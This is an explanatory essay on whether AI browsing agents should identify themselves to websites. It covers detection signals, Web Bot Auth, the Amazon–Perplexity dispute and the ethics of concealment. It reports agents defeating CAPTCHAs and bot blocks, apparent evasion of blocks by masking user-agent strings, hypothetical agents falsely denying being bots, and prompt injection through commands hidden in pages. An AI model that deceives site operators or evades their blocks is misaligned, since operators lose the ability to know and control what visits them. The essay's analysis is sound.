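# Undisclosed browsing by AI agents and the analogy with ad blockers, Tor and screen readers

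## How a website learns what is visiting it, and what an AI agent can leave unsaid

AI browsing agents are programs that use an AI model to load web pages, click, fill in forms and buy things on a person's instruction. A user might ask one to book a trip, and the agent then compares flights on travel sites and pays. Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer such agents. Most site operators built their pages for people who browse by hand, and some want to know when software is doing the browsing. Amazon has sued Perplexity partly over this.

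Many AI agents don't tell websites that they are AI agents. Some of the companies that make them, and others who defend the practice, argue that agents don't need to, because an agent acts for its user and a site operator who learned of it could treat that user worse. They add that nobody makes people declare their use of ad blockers (which strip advertisements from a page), Tor (a network that hides where a visitor connects from) or screen readers (which speak a page aloud, mainly for blind users). Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what a website learns about any visitor, and which part of that an agent withholds by not identifying itself.

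### What one page request carries

When someone at home opens a product page in Chrome, her computer first connects to the site and sends her IP address, which the site needs in order to reply. The address does not name her, but commercial services sort addresses into home lines and data centres and flag those with a history of abuse. This gives the site operator a first hint about the visitor before any page has loaded.

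The browser and server then agree on encryption. The browser's first message lists the encryption methods it supports, and because this list differs between programs, it roughly identifies the software. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found 21 distinct patterns of this kind when they sent people, older scraping tools and six AI agents to websites they had built as traps (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*).

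The request is a few lines of text. In one of them, the User-Agent string, the browser or other client identifies itself. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* gives an example in which Chrome's string contains "Chrome/149.0.0.0" and the operating system, but also the names of rival browsers, because browsers copied one another's strings to stay compatible. The client can put any text in this string. Another line holds cookies, small pieces of data that the site stored in the browser earlier and the browser now sends back. If the visitor has logged in, a cookie ties the request to her account, so the site operator has her name and order history even if the other lines reveal little.

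Once the page loads, its scripts can query the browser for attributes that help identify it, which is called browser fingerprinting. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) lists the usual attributes as browser type and version, operating system, screen resolution and installed fonts. Each value is common, but the combination often comes close to identifying one machine, even without cookies. A script can also expose a false User-Agent string by comparing the version in it with the version the browser reports elsewhere.

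Scripts can also log behaviour, such as when each key is pressed, how far the page scrolls and where the pointer moves. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) set up a dummy website with flight booking, a shop and a forum, ran seven agents through about 1,000 trials each, and had 56 undergraduates do the same tasks. The students' pointers moved in continuous paths, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the spot they clicked. Several agents pasted text or filled a whole field at once, and those that typed left gaps of a few milliseconds or less between keys.

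### Where the agent runs

How many of these signals change when an agent takes over depends on whose machine sends the requests.

Perplexity's Comet is a complete browser with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension to a browser the user already has. In this arrangement, as Educated Guesswork explains, the AI model usually runs on a company's servers, which receive the page's content and return instructions for the browser on the user's machine to carry out. The requests therefore come from the user's home IP address, and if the agent shares the browser's cookies, it is logged in as the user. The User-Agent string is typically an ordinary Chrome-like one, and the fingerprint is largely that of the user's computer. Wang and colleagues got identical browser fingerprints from three different agents on the same Mac. By default, then, the site receives almost exactly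 what it would receive from the user in person, apart from the agent's unusual typing and jumping pointer.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent instead works in a browser on servers controlled by the agent operator (the company that makes and runs the agent). In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, it always connected from a data centre and reported an unusual 13 processor cores and a screen size that no other tool shared. It also identifies itself to websites, by a method described below. Skyvern and the hosted version of Browser Use, two agents from smaller developers, are harder to pick out because they mostly reached the test sites through residential proxies, which are relays that route traffic through home internet addresses. ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern keep cookies between sessions, so an agent on a remote server can also stay logged in to a site.

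The simplest arrangement is a fetcher. When a chatbot needs a web page to answer a user's question, the chatbot operator's server just requests the page and takes the text. A fetcher typically runs no scripts, so it leaves no browser fingerprint and no clicks. Requests from the big companies' fetchers tend to include the fetcher's name, such as ChatGPT-User or Perplexity-User. Fayolle and colleagues left chatbots that retrieve pages this way out of their tests because detecting or blocking them was trivial.

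One company can visit websites for the same customer in more than one way. Wang and colleagues switched on the free AI-blocking controls of Cloudflare, which provides hosting and security for a large share of websites. The controls stopped Perplexity-User requests from Perplexity's servers, but Perplexity's Comet browser, running on the test machine, still finished its tasks.

### Robots.txt, CAPTCHAs and bot detection

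A site operator who wants to keep some automated visitors out can start with robots.txt, a text file at the root of the site. It names crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) and lists the paths they should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and a rule for a named crawler has little effect on a visitor that identifies itself as Chrome. Of the tools Fayolle and colleagues tried, robots.txt stopped only one, a scraping program that obeys it by default. The other simple scrapers never requested the file.

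A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a test meant to distinguish humans from computers. Designers moved from distorted text to pictures, puzzles and small games as machine learning systems became able to solve the earlier tests. People who run bots can also pay workers to solve the puzzles. Newer versions show only a checkbox, or nothing at all, and rely on cursor movement, cookies and device history. Some of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested in early 2026 got through every defence on the trap sites, including CAPTCHAs, so a solved CAPTCHA is now weak evidence that a person is present.

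Bot detection services combine the signals described on the previous pages to judge each visit. The site operator can then block the visitor, slow it down or set it a challenge. This works very well in the laboratory. A classifier that Fayolle and colleagues trained identified the right category of visitor 60% of the time from the network address alone, 93% from the browser fingerprint and 99% from all the signals together. Wang and colleagues got weaker results from browser fingerprints (a score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect) but scored above 0.99 with behaviour.

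Those figures make the method look better than it is. Both classifiers chose from a short list of visitors included in their training data, and the human visits in the study by Fayolle and colleagues all came from the researchers' own two machines. When Wang and colleagues trained on two tasks and tested on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, though adding browser fingerprints brought it back above 0.93. Cloudflare's free controls, a product in actual use, did far worse, fully blocking only one of the seven agents, Manus. Manus also appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, and Wang and colleagues think the block probably worked because Manus identifies itself. When an agent doesn't identify itself, the site operator has to guess from the traces it leaves.

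### How an agent can declare itself

The simple way for an AI agent to identify itself is to send a distinct User-Agent string and publish the network addresses it uses. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes weaknesses in both methods. Anyone can copy the string. An agent built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, may also need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, so the same string has to identify both the browser and the agent. Addresses rented from a cloud company have several layers of owners and may have a bad reputation from an earlier tenant, and buying addresses is expensive.

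Their proposal, known as Web Bot Auth, is to sign each request. It goes as follows.

1. The agent operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. For each request the agent uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers, at a minimum, the site that the agent is contacting and the web address of the public key, and it has an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead.
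3. Three extra lines in the request carry the signature, a description of what it covers, and the key's address.
4. The site fetches the public key, stores it for later visits, and checks the signature against it.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major note that it does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. Someone who captures a minimal signed request can also reuse its signature on the same site until the signature expires.

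Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. Meunier (2025), who works at Cloudflare, announced the first two drafts in May 2025 to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's protocols. The IETF's dedicated Web Bot Auth group adopted *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* on 1 September 2026, and the current version expires in March 2027 unless a new one replaces it (IETF, 2026). The group is also considering a separate proposal for anonymous bot authentication, which was on the agenda for the IETF's July meeting (IETF, 2026). Several bot detection companies already check signatures. Agent operators can choose whether to sign, and under the draft each site operator decides how to treat signed and unsigned visitors.

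### Disclosing the kind of visitor and disclosing the person

An AI agent discloses itself by telling the site that an agent is acting. It does not have to say who the user is, and a site operator can know either fact without the other. When Comet shops in a logged-in Amazon account, Amazon has the customer's name and purchase history but is not told that software is doing the clicking. When ChatGPT Agent opens a newspaper article without logging in, its signature lets the publisher recognise ChatGPT Agent but does not name the person who sent it.

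Meunier and Major build the same separation into Web Bot Auth. They leave the authentication of human users out of the protocol, and they warn that a key tied to one person would let others track that person, while a key for a company or service avoids the problem. A signature still reveals somewhat more than the kind of visitor, because it also points to a particular operator's key. An agent could in principle disclose less.

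Most web requests carry no signature. A site operator who receives an unsigned request cannot tell from the missing signature whether a person or a program sent it, or whether the sender is trying to avoid detection. Sending an unsigned request is therefore not in itself a claim to be human.

### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest count. The researchers began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that could act with little supervision, were open to the public, and had either a large following or a prominent developer. Thirteen of the 30 are tools for automating business work, twelve are chat applications and only five are browser agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent and set 31 December 2025 as the cut-off for inclusion. They worked from public documents, websites and demonstrations and did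 not test how the agents behave. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries; 23% replied in some form, and four gave substantive comments.

For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI is at work. This count covers disclosure to the people who deal with an agent as well as to websites, and an agent may still identify itself even if its developer hasn't documented it. As for websites specifically, seven of the 30 agents publish stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges that a site operator can check a visitor against, while six explicitly use Chrome-like strings together with home or local IP addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. At least 17 belong to neither the group of seven nor the group of six, and for 16 the researchers found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the agent accesses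 web pages. Six developers state that their crawlers respect robots.txt, but agents that carry out tasks for a user often ignore it.

The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry lists no published User-Agent string. It cites one source reporting that Comet's requests seem to come from the user's home IP address. Its evidence for the claim that Comet sends the same string as Chrome is second-hand, from third-party accounts, although Amazon alleges the same in its complaint.

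Later figures exist only for smaller samples. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues listed four of their seven agents as not taking part in Web Bot Auth: Comet, Skyvern, Browser Use and OpenAI's Atlas. Fayolle and colleagues recorded actual traffic in January and February 2026 and observed ChatGPT Agent sending its signature. So OpenAI signs requests from the agent that runs on its own servers, but not those from Atlas, its browser for the user's machine. An unsigned agent request from that machine is much harder to tell from the user's own.

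## The argument for undisclosed agents, premise by premise

In August 2025, Amazon asked Perplexity to make its Comet agent identify itself, and Perplexity refused. Amazon's lawyers threatened to sue on 31 October. Perplexity replied in a blog post, *Bullying is not innovation*, accusing Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It argued that people should be free to choose their own AI assistants for shopping and that Amazon was trying to stop them.

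Perplexity made a fuller case in April 2026, when it asked an appeals court to lift an injunction against Comet's agent. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), it argued that the agent works inside the browser on the user's computer, starts only when she switches it on, and never sends Perplexity more than she can see in the window. In Perplexity's view, a user who opens Amazon in Comet is the one visiting the site, just as a Safari user, rather than Apple, is the visitor. Perplexity also denied any legal duty to give Comet a particular User-Agent string. It claimed that Amazon wanted a different string so it could recognise the agent, block it and make customers look at advertisements.

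Perplexity's allies added the comparisons with other tools. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Firefox maker Mozilla and three other organisations warn that Amazon's position would let websites forbid password managers and screen readers. In *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) extends the list to ad blockers, translation tools and extensions that give pages a dark background.

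Put together, the argument goes as follows.

1. The agent is the user's instrument and has the permissions that the user has.
2. A site operator who knows that an agent is acting will treat the user worse.
3. The site operator isn't entitled to treat the user worse on that ground.
4. People may keep quiet about ad blockers, Tor and screen readers for the same reason.
5. There is no relevant difference between agents and those tools.

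Therefore an agent may keep quiet too.

The premises form two arguments. Premises 1 to 3 would justify not disclosing an agent even without the analogy to ad blockers and similar tools. Premises 4 and 5 use that analogy to persuade someone who is unsure of premise 3. If she already accepts that a shop has no claim to know about a customer's screen reader, perhaps she should accept that it has no claim to know about the customer's agent.

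The third premise matters more than the second. A seventeen-year-old buying beer knows that the shop will refuse him if it learns his age, but he isn't entitled to hide it, because the shop would be right to refuse. Amazon hardly disputes that it might restrict agents it can recognise. Its lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Amazon wants agents to identify themselves partly so that it can monitor them and restrict harmful conduct. Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether Amazon may restrict agents in this way.

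### Whether the user's permission covers the agent

Premise 1 is less obvious than the comparison with Safari makes it look, because Comet's agent chooses what to buy and Safari doesn't. The agent reads the page, picks a product and puts it in the basket. In that respect it is more like an assistant the user has hired, and permission given to one person doesn't always extend to the people she sends. For example, she can usually send a friend to collect a parcel, but not to use her gym membership.

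News/Media Alliance, a trade association for publishers, used this kind of reasoning in a brief supporting Amazon. It argued that users can't "pass along" their access to password-protected pages to a third party that the site's owner has expressly told to keep out. EFF and its co-signatories deny that any third party gets in. They point out that only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon's servers, and that it never sends her password to Perplexity's servers. On their account, Comet is a tool the user operates, so she isn't passing her access along to anyone.

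The appeals court agreed with Perplexity in August 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website under the federal anti-hacking law. This supports premise 1, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should identify itself, because a user can have the right to visit a site and might still have a duty to answer the site's questions about how she is browsing.

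### The tradition of putting users first

Premise 1 draws on the old idea that a browser acts for its user. Engineers call a browser a "user agent", and in *The Case for User Agent Extremism*, Dash (2013) took the phrase to mean software that does what its users want. He also worried that powerful companies would make browsers act for the companies instead.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, made the idea into a rule called the priority of constituencies. When interests conflict, users come first, followed by web page authors, browser makers, the people who write the standards, and finally theoretical purity. The current version, in *Web Platform Design Principles* (W3C, 2026), tells designers to "always put user needs above all", but adds that the principle isn't absolute. *The Priority of Constituencies Needs a Rewrite* (Notarte, 2023)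 quotes an older version, which gives burdens on users "more weight" than burdens on authors. The older wording leaves more room for a disclosure rule, because a large burden on a site operator could outweigh a small benefit to a user.

The Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF, took a similar position in RFC 8890, Nottingham's *The Internet is for End Users*. Nottingham argues that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. He counts people represented by software as end users, which helps the defenders of agents. He also explains that a browser acts as an intermediary, letting a person read a page without giving the website unrestricted access to her computer. Because she can switch browsers fairly easily, browser makers have a reason to look after her.

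Mozilla's vision for the web (2022) applies the idea to particular tools. People who browse with assistive technology "need not ask the site's permission", and people who want to block trackers can block them. Site authors design the default experience, but individuals have the final say in how to interpret the site.

The tradition now explicitly covers AI agents. W3C's draft *Web User Agents* (July 2026) classes generative AI systems that act for a person as user agents, alongside browsers, and gives all user agents duties of protection, honesty and loyalty. The duty of honesty is owed to the user. The duty of protection includes limiting what websites learn to what the user is willing to reveal, so an agent that announced itself against her wishes would arguably breach that duty. But the draft also allows a user agent to help its user make a credible commitment to a site in return for a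 service, and to keep that commitment afterwards. A user could therefore agree to disclosure as a condition of entry without her agent being disloyal. The draft may still change, and W3C and its members have not endorsed it.

All this supports premise 1 well, along with the view that software may serve a user in ways a site operator dislikes, but it gives much less support to premise 3. The priority of constituencies and RFC 8890 are guidance for people who design standards, and neither covers which visitors a site operator should accept. Nottingham also counts sellers and publishers as end users, and when the needs of different end users conflict, he asks the IETF to minimize harm rather than favor whoever is visiting the site. The two sources are not independent either, since Nottingham credits the priority of constituencies as an influence and W3C cites RFC 8890.

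### Agentic browsing as one more browser feature

Eric Rescorla, whose team at Mozilla wrote up this view in the company's vision for the web, has applied it to Comet on his blog, Educated Guesswork. He starts from a long-running disagreement over who controls a visit to a website, in which he firmly sides with users. Website owners want the browser to display whatever they send, including ads, while users want it to rearrange, translate or block things for them.

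Rescorla then asks what Amazon loses when a customer uses an agent. Many Amazon searches return sponsored products, which sellers have paid to place near the top. An agent can skip these and rank everything by the customer's own preferences. Amazon could in principle let other companies build shopping apps on a software interface to its catalogue, but the terms of its existing interface forbid apps that imitate Amazon's own shopping functions. An agentic browser gives the customer a different shopping experience without Amazon's help, because the agent works directly on the ordinary pages. Rescorla notes that nobody downloads Comet and uses it on Amazon by accident, so the customer has chosen this experience over Amazon's.

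Rescorla's main argument is that Amazon's reasoning would apply to much more than agents. Amazon sets terms that require agents to identify themselves, Comet doesn't comply, and Amazon therefore holds Perplexity responsible for the harm. By the same reasoning, a site whose terms banned ad blockers could block Brave, a browser with a built-in ad blocker, and sue its maker for not saying so in the User-Agent string. Rescorla thinks this would break the bargain the web depends on, in which companies can offer elaborate services to anyone without a download and, in exchange, users choose the software that displays them. He concludes that agentic browsing is "just another browser feature".

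The ad blocker example is a good objection to Amazon's reasoning, since a rule that lets site operators dictate any visitor's software would also apply to Brave. But it doesn't establish premise 5. Rescorla shows that Amazon's argument doesn't depend on anything special about agents. Someone else could still identify a feature that sets agents apart and propose a narrower rule based on it.

The same gap appears in the ACLU's argument that any software that works automatically on pages a user has logged in to does basically what Amazon objects to. That is a good reason not to make such behaviour a federal offence. But asking an agent to identify itself is a much smaller demand, and someone can support it while thinking Amazon's use of the anti-hacking law was a mistake.

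Educated Guesswork contains one possibly relevant difference between AI agents and tools like ad blockers. AI models don't reliably separate their user's instructions from the text they are reading, so an attacker can take over an agent by hiding commands in a page or product photo. The agent might then buy things or post fake reviews in the customer's name. Nobody yet knows how to fully prevent this attack, which is called prompt injection. An ad blocker isn't exposed to it, because it doesn't follow instructions it finds in a product description. Rescorla replies that a serious flaw in an ordinary browser would allow attacks just as bad, and he asks whether Amazon also worries about browser makers who are slow to fix theirs. That is a fair question about Amazon's motives, but it doesn't remove the difference between agents and ad blockers.

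### When an argument by analogy works

Suppose a library lets readers bring in pencils, and a reader argues that he may therefore bring in coffee, since both are small things that people carry around. The library allows pencils because they help people work and rarely ruin the books. Coffee may help people work too, but it is more likely to ruin the books. An argument like this succeeds only if the feature that the two things share is the one that justifies the permission.

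Philosophers of science have a similar test. Mary Hesse argued in the 1960s that shared properties support a prediction only if, in the familiar case, they are causally connected to the property being predicted. Paul Bartha, who wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on analogy, gives a more general version. The arguer should be able to explain how the shared features lead to the conclusion in the familiar case, and there should be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new one.

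AI agents, ad blockers, Tor and screen readers are all software that a person chooses, that works for her, and that a site operator might not like. But the same is true of a program that a ticket tout uses to buy hundreds of seats, and few people would say that he may hide his program for that reason. So the justification for not disclosing the other three tools must include something more, and it may differ for each of them.

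An ad blocker changes a page on the user's own computer, and its use may be acceptable because what appears on her screen is her own business. If that is the reason, it plainly covers an agent that summarises a page she has opened. It less clearly covers an agent that places an order, because the order changes something on the shop's side.

A screen reader can reveal that its user is disabled. W3C objects to any feature that would let websites detect assistive technology, because people who rely on it might then feel unsafe opening unfamiliar pages. This reason doesn't depend on the site operator treating them badly. A blind person might not want every shop she visits to know that she is blind, even if they would all treat her well. Premises 2 and 3 justify silence by the bad treatment that would follow disclosure, so it is doubtful that premise 4 can appeal to "the same reason". Concern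 about revealing a disability also supports nondisclosure more clearly for a blind person's agent than for everybody's.

With Tor, the reason may be that people need to read and write without anyone tracing them. Whether this reason also applies to undisclosed agents depends on how much a site operator learns about a person when told that an agent is acting for her.

The comparison could therefore succeed for one tool and fail for the other two, so each needs its own examination. The other tools that Perplexity's allies defend vary just as much. A brief by EFF and its co-signatories cites a study in which researchers used browser automation to send booking requests to Airbnb hosts, and found that hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. The researchers had to conceal the test because hosts who knew about it might have behaved differently,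 a reason that doesn't apply to a shopping agent. The brief also defends the Internet Archive's crawler, which saves copies of web pages and uses the published name archive.org_bot.

### Delivery apps, travel agencies and personal shoppers

Amazon draws its own analogy with food delivery apps and restaurants, delivery services and shops, and online travel agencies and airlines. It says an app that offers to buy things from another company on a customer's behalf should "operate openly" and accept that company's decision not to take part.

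This analogy has to pass the same test as Perplexity's. A restaurant needs to know about a delivery app largely because it deals with the app, which sends a courier for the food and has to pay for it. When a customer buys through Comet, Amazon deals with her, charging her card, shipping to her address and handling her returns, so it mostly lacks the restaurant's reason for wanting to know.

The comparison with a travel agency fits an earlier Perplexity product much better. In November 2024, according to Kaba, Perplexity was placing customers' "Buy with Pro" orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity had put itself between Amazon and the buyer, as a travel agency does with an airline and its passengers. It agreed to stop placing orders this way.

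Amazon doesn't seem to follow its own rule consistently. Its "Buy for Me" tool uses an AI agent to buy from other retailers' websites. PPC Land reports that Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon listed independent retailers' products this way without their knowledge or permission, including Perplexity's own merchandise. If that is right, it weakens Amazon's claim that such businesses operate openly, though it doesn't show that the retailers had no right to be told.

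Perplexity's side prefers to compare the agent to a personal shopper. Wealthy people have long had assistants to run their errands, and Rescorla, writing on Educated Guesswork, describes AI agents as a way for many more people to have one. According to PPC Land, even the judge who granted the injunction against Comet said at the hearing that "people ought to be allowed to bring these kinds of shopping assistants in", although she felt bound by the breadth of the anti-hacking law.

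A personal shopper is a better analogy for Comet than a delivery app, because she takes her client's side and can ignore the shop's displays. A shop wouldn't normally ask who she is buying for. But the staff can see that she is the one choosing the goods, and can speak to her if something goes wrong. Comet's agent shops inside the customer's account, so by default Amazon sees only the customer.

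## Saying nothing, posing as a human, and getting past a block

A restaurant critic usually books a table without mentioning her job, so that the kitchen treats her like any other customer. She is concealing that she is a critic, but she hasn't lied or defied a refusal. If the waiter asks what she does and she says she is a dentist, she is also lying. If instead the owner has told her not to come back and she returns on a friend's booking, she is concealing that she is a critic and defying the owner's refusal, but not lying.

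People arguing about AI agents use "concealment" to mean three different things. Passive non-disclosure means sending no signal that an agent is acting, without asserting anything false. Active impersonation means sending signals chosen to make the agent look like a human browsing by hand. Evasion means changing the agent's signals or route to get past a block the site has already applied. An agent can evade a block without impersonating anyone, for example by returning from a new IP address after the site blocks the old one.

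In its complaint against Perplexity, which Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon conflates failing to identify an agent with posing as a human, though an agent can do the first without the second. Amazon objects that Perplexity set up Comet "to not identify" its agent, alleges that Comet falsely reports itself as Chrome (disputed in the court case), and concludes that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer".

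Whether a request counts as evasion can also depend on why someone sent it. In June 2024 the blogger Robb Knight reported that Perplexity was fetching pages without the User-Agent string or IP addresses it advertised, so he could not block it. Werdmuller (2024), in *Perplexity AI Is Lying about Their User Agent*, guessed that Perplexity did this to avoid blocks. If he was right, the requests were evasion at any site that had already blocked Perplexity, but at other sites they would only have kept its name out of the logs.

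### Five cases, from a plain browser string to a denial

Here are five things an agent might do, from the least concealment to the most.

1. The agent works inside an ordinary browser, which sends its usual string. Claude for Chrome runs in Chrome itself, so the string is accurate and simply leaves the agent out.
2. The agent works inside one browser, which sends the string of another.
3. The agent clicks and types with the timing of a human hand.
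4. The agent ticks a box labelled "I am not a robot".
5. Someone asks the agent whether it is a bot, and it answers no.

Philosophers distinguish lying from misleading, and both from keeping quiet. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as stating something you believe to be false to another person, intending them to believe it. Under this definition, a statement requires conventional signs, such as words, a nod or semaphore, so wearing a wig or faking a limp doesn't count as lying.

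Deceiving is broader, because it only requires intentionally causing a false belief. Kant's example is a man who packs his bags as if for a holiday to catch a thief. He may fool the thief without telling him anything. People can also deceive by telling the truth. In another of Mahon's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him last night.

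Philosophers disagree about whether keeping quiet can be deception. On one view it isn't, because preventing someone from learning a truth leaves her ignorant rather than mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan still count hiding a truth as deception. Joseph Ellin takes a middle position in a passage quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*. He counts deliberate withholding as deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion, and adds that a deliberate deceiver must want this to happen.

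An agent working in ordinary Chrome does not disclose that it is an agent. A shop manager who has never thought about agents doesn't know that one is visiting. If she assumes that all her customers browse by hand, she has a false belief, and on Ellin's definition the agent's operator deceives her if it keeps quiet so that she will go on believing it.

A developer who adds pauses so that detection software will mistake the agent for a person is creating false evidence, even though the agent states nothing. Adding a pause to let a slow page finish loading isn't deceptive. In their tests, Wang and colleagues saw little sign of agents imitating human behaviour.

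The "I am not a robot" box is a harder case. Ticking it is much closer to making a statement than to wearing a disguise, because people usually tick a box to agree to the sentence next to it. A defender of agents could say that "I" refers to the user, who isn't a robot. Rescorla grants on Educated Guesswork that an agent may claim to be human in places such as CAPTCHAs, but considers this the whole point of agentic browsing. Even if "I" means the user, the tick misleads the site operator, who put the box there to find out whether a person is at the controls. If the agent gets the user to tick the box and then takes over again, the statement is true but may still mislead the operator.

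An agent's "no" to the question "Are you a bot?" is a lie if anyone behind it intends to deceive. An AI model may have no beliefs, in which case the intention has to come from a person. A company that instructs its agent to deny being a bot is lying through the agent. If the model denies it without being instructed to, the statement is false but may not be a lie, though it can still mislead whoever asked.

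### How browsers came to carry one another's names

Sending another browser's User-Agent string is the hardest case to classify, because browser makers have long copied one another's strings. WebAIM's *History of the browser user-agent string* describes an early example. Netscape's first browser identified itself as Mozilla and, unlike its predecessor Mosaic, could display frames, which divide a page into separate panes. Website owners began to read the User-Agent string and send frames only to Mozilla. Microsoft's Internet Explorer could also display frames but didn't receive them, so Microsoft made it identify itself as "Mozilla/1.22 (compatible; MSIE 2.0; Windows 95)".

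Site owners sent better pages to browsers that used Gecko, the engine in Mozilla's later browsers. The makers of Konqueror, a Linux browser, therefore added the words "like Gecko" to its user-agent string. Apple built Safari from Konqueror's engine and kept the phrase, and Google copied Safari's string for Chrome. Opera gave users a menu for choosing which browser to impersonate.

Browser makers have practical reasons to keep the messy format of their user-agent strings. Many sites check every browser's string with the same code, as the Chromium Blog (2011) explained, so browsers need to keep their formats consistent with each other. Chromium's *User-Agent* documentation warns that changing the format can cause servers to reject requests.

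All these browsers still put their own name, or an abbreviation of it, somewhere in the string. Vivaldi, a small browser based on Chromium, stopped doing so for most sites in a release announced in December 2019. The company complained in *User Agent Changes* that sites often blocked its browser, or sent it broken pages, purely because of the name. Its staff tested this by changing one letter, to "Vivaldo" for example, and concluded that some sites were targeting the exact word. Vivaldi decided to give its name only to its own sites and four search engines, and to send every other site a string that looked identical to Chrome's. The company accepted that Vivaldi would disappear from rankings of browser popularity as a result.

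The blocking may have been less common than Vivaldi suggested. The Register's *Vivaldi opens up an exciting new front in the browser wars* (2019) describes a test of three of the sites in question using Vivaldi's old user-agent string. Google Docs and WhatsApp worked, and only Microsoft Teams blocked the browser.

Vivaldi still withholds its name from all but about six partner sites. Desktop users can reveal it in client hints, which are newer lines in a request that give the browser's brand separately from the user-agent string. The setting, described in Vivaldi's *User Agent Brand Masking*, also lets them report Chrome, Edge or no brand.

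Brave sends a Chrome string too. The example in 51Degrees' *Detect Brave Browser and version* doesn't mention Brave, although Brave's client hints name it when switched on. The omission seems deliberate. In *Does not work with the latest brave browser*, GitHub user chaitanyapotti (2021) complained that a browser-detection tool was reporting Brave as Chrome, and the tool's maintainer replied that Brave had decided to drop its own string.

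### Whether sending Chrome's string is a false assertion

A browser that sends Chrome's user-agent string when it isn't Chrome appears to be making a false statement. The best defence is that the string is a compatibility code, used to get the pages a site would send to Chrome, and that nobody takes it as a statement about what the browser is.

In a parallel case from Mahon, a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", and both understand this to mean that she doesn't want to see him. The servant isn't lying, because he doesn't intend the visitor to believe that she is out. Similarly, on one of Thomas Carson's definitions, a lie requires a setting in which the speaker guarantees that her words are true, so two hardened negotiators who both expect bluffing don't lie when they misstate their highest price.

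Some technical documents support this reading. RFC 9110, the standard for HTTP (the protocol that carries web requests), discourages developers from using other products' names to declare compatibility. But if a browser masquerades as another, the standard lets the site assume that the user wants the pages meant for that other browser. WICG's *User-Agent Client Hints*, a draft edited by Google staff that is not a W3C standard, says that browser strings contain "a fair number of lies". It also allows browsers to give fictitious values for some client hints, such as the device model, for privacy or compatibility. In Microsoft's *2.2.1.2.3 User-Agent*, part of a protocol specification, the client sends an Internet Explorer 5.5 string unless its developer prefers the product's own name.

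However, some sites still trust user-agent strings, so Vivaldi can copy Chrome's to get into sites that would otherwise block it. Vivaldi compares this to giving someone else's name to get into an exclusive club, which only works if the bouncer believes it. People who measure browser popularity also rely on the strings. Ctrl.blog's *How to detect Brave despite it not having a unique User-Agent* complains that nobody can independently verify how many people use Brave, and argues that browser etiquette requires each browser to send its own name.

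Some people take the user-agent string as evidence of which browser is in use, but it is poor evidence of who or what is operating that browser. Claude for Chrome truthfully sends Chrome's string while an agent does the clicking, so a site operator who reads "Chrome" as "human" is mistaken even when the string is accurate. An agent that borrows Chrome's string ordinarily misstates the product without claiming that a human is browsing, which is closer to passive non-disclosure of the agent than to active impersonation of a human.

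Makers of robots have a different custom from makers of browsers. O'Reilly's *Robotic HTTP* recommends that robots send some basic identifying information, and notes that most do, usually in the User-Agent string. An AI agent in a browser belongs partly to both traditions, so its maker can't settle the matter just by citing Vivaldi. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues interfaces between programs, argues that false User-Agent strings were tolerable when they only distorted visitor statistics, but are less so when a site uses them to decide whether an AI agent may read its content.

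The defence is much weaker when a site operator has asked agents to mark themselves and treats unmarked visitors as people. Mahon describes the case of Eric Meza, a prospective juror in California who neither spoke nor raised his hand when the court asked questions. The law treated his silence as a negative answer, and he was guilty of perjury. An agent that sends an unmarked Chrome user-agent string to a site that requires agents to identify themselves may be doing what Meza did.

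Asking for a signal doesn't always give its absence a meaning, though. Suppose a householder puts up a sign saying that anyone who walks past without waving supports Liverpool. An Everton fan who doesn't wave hasn't lied about his team. Meza, by contrast, was in court and had to answer. For an unmarked visit to mean "no agent here", the visitor should at least know about the request, and should have agreed to it or have some other duty to respond. A sentence deep in the terms of a site the user has never visited before hardly meets these conditions. A letter to the agent operator, or a condition the user accepted when she opened her account, comes much closer. The operator could still argue that it owes the site no answer, but it couldn't claim that nobody draws conclusions from its silence.

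### Who has a right to the truth

Browser makers can also argue that, even if the borrowed name in the user-agent string is a false statement rather than a code, some site operators have no right to the true name. The WICG draft calls it "outright wrong" for sites to want to keep out the users of certain browsers.

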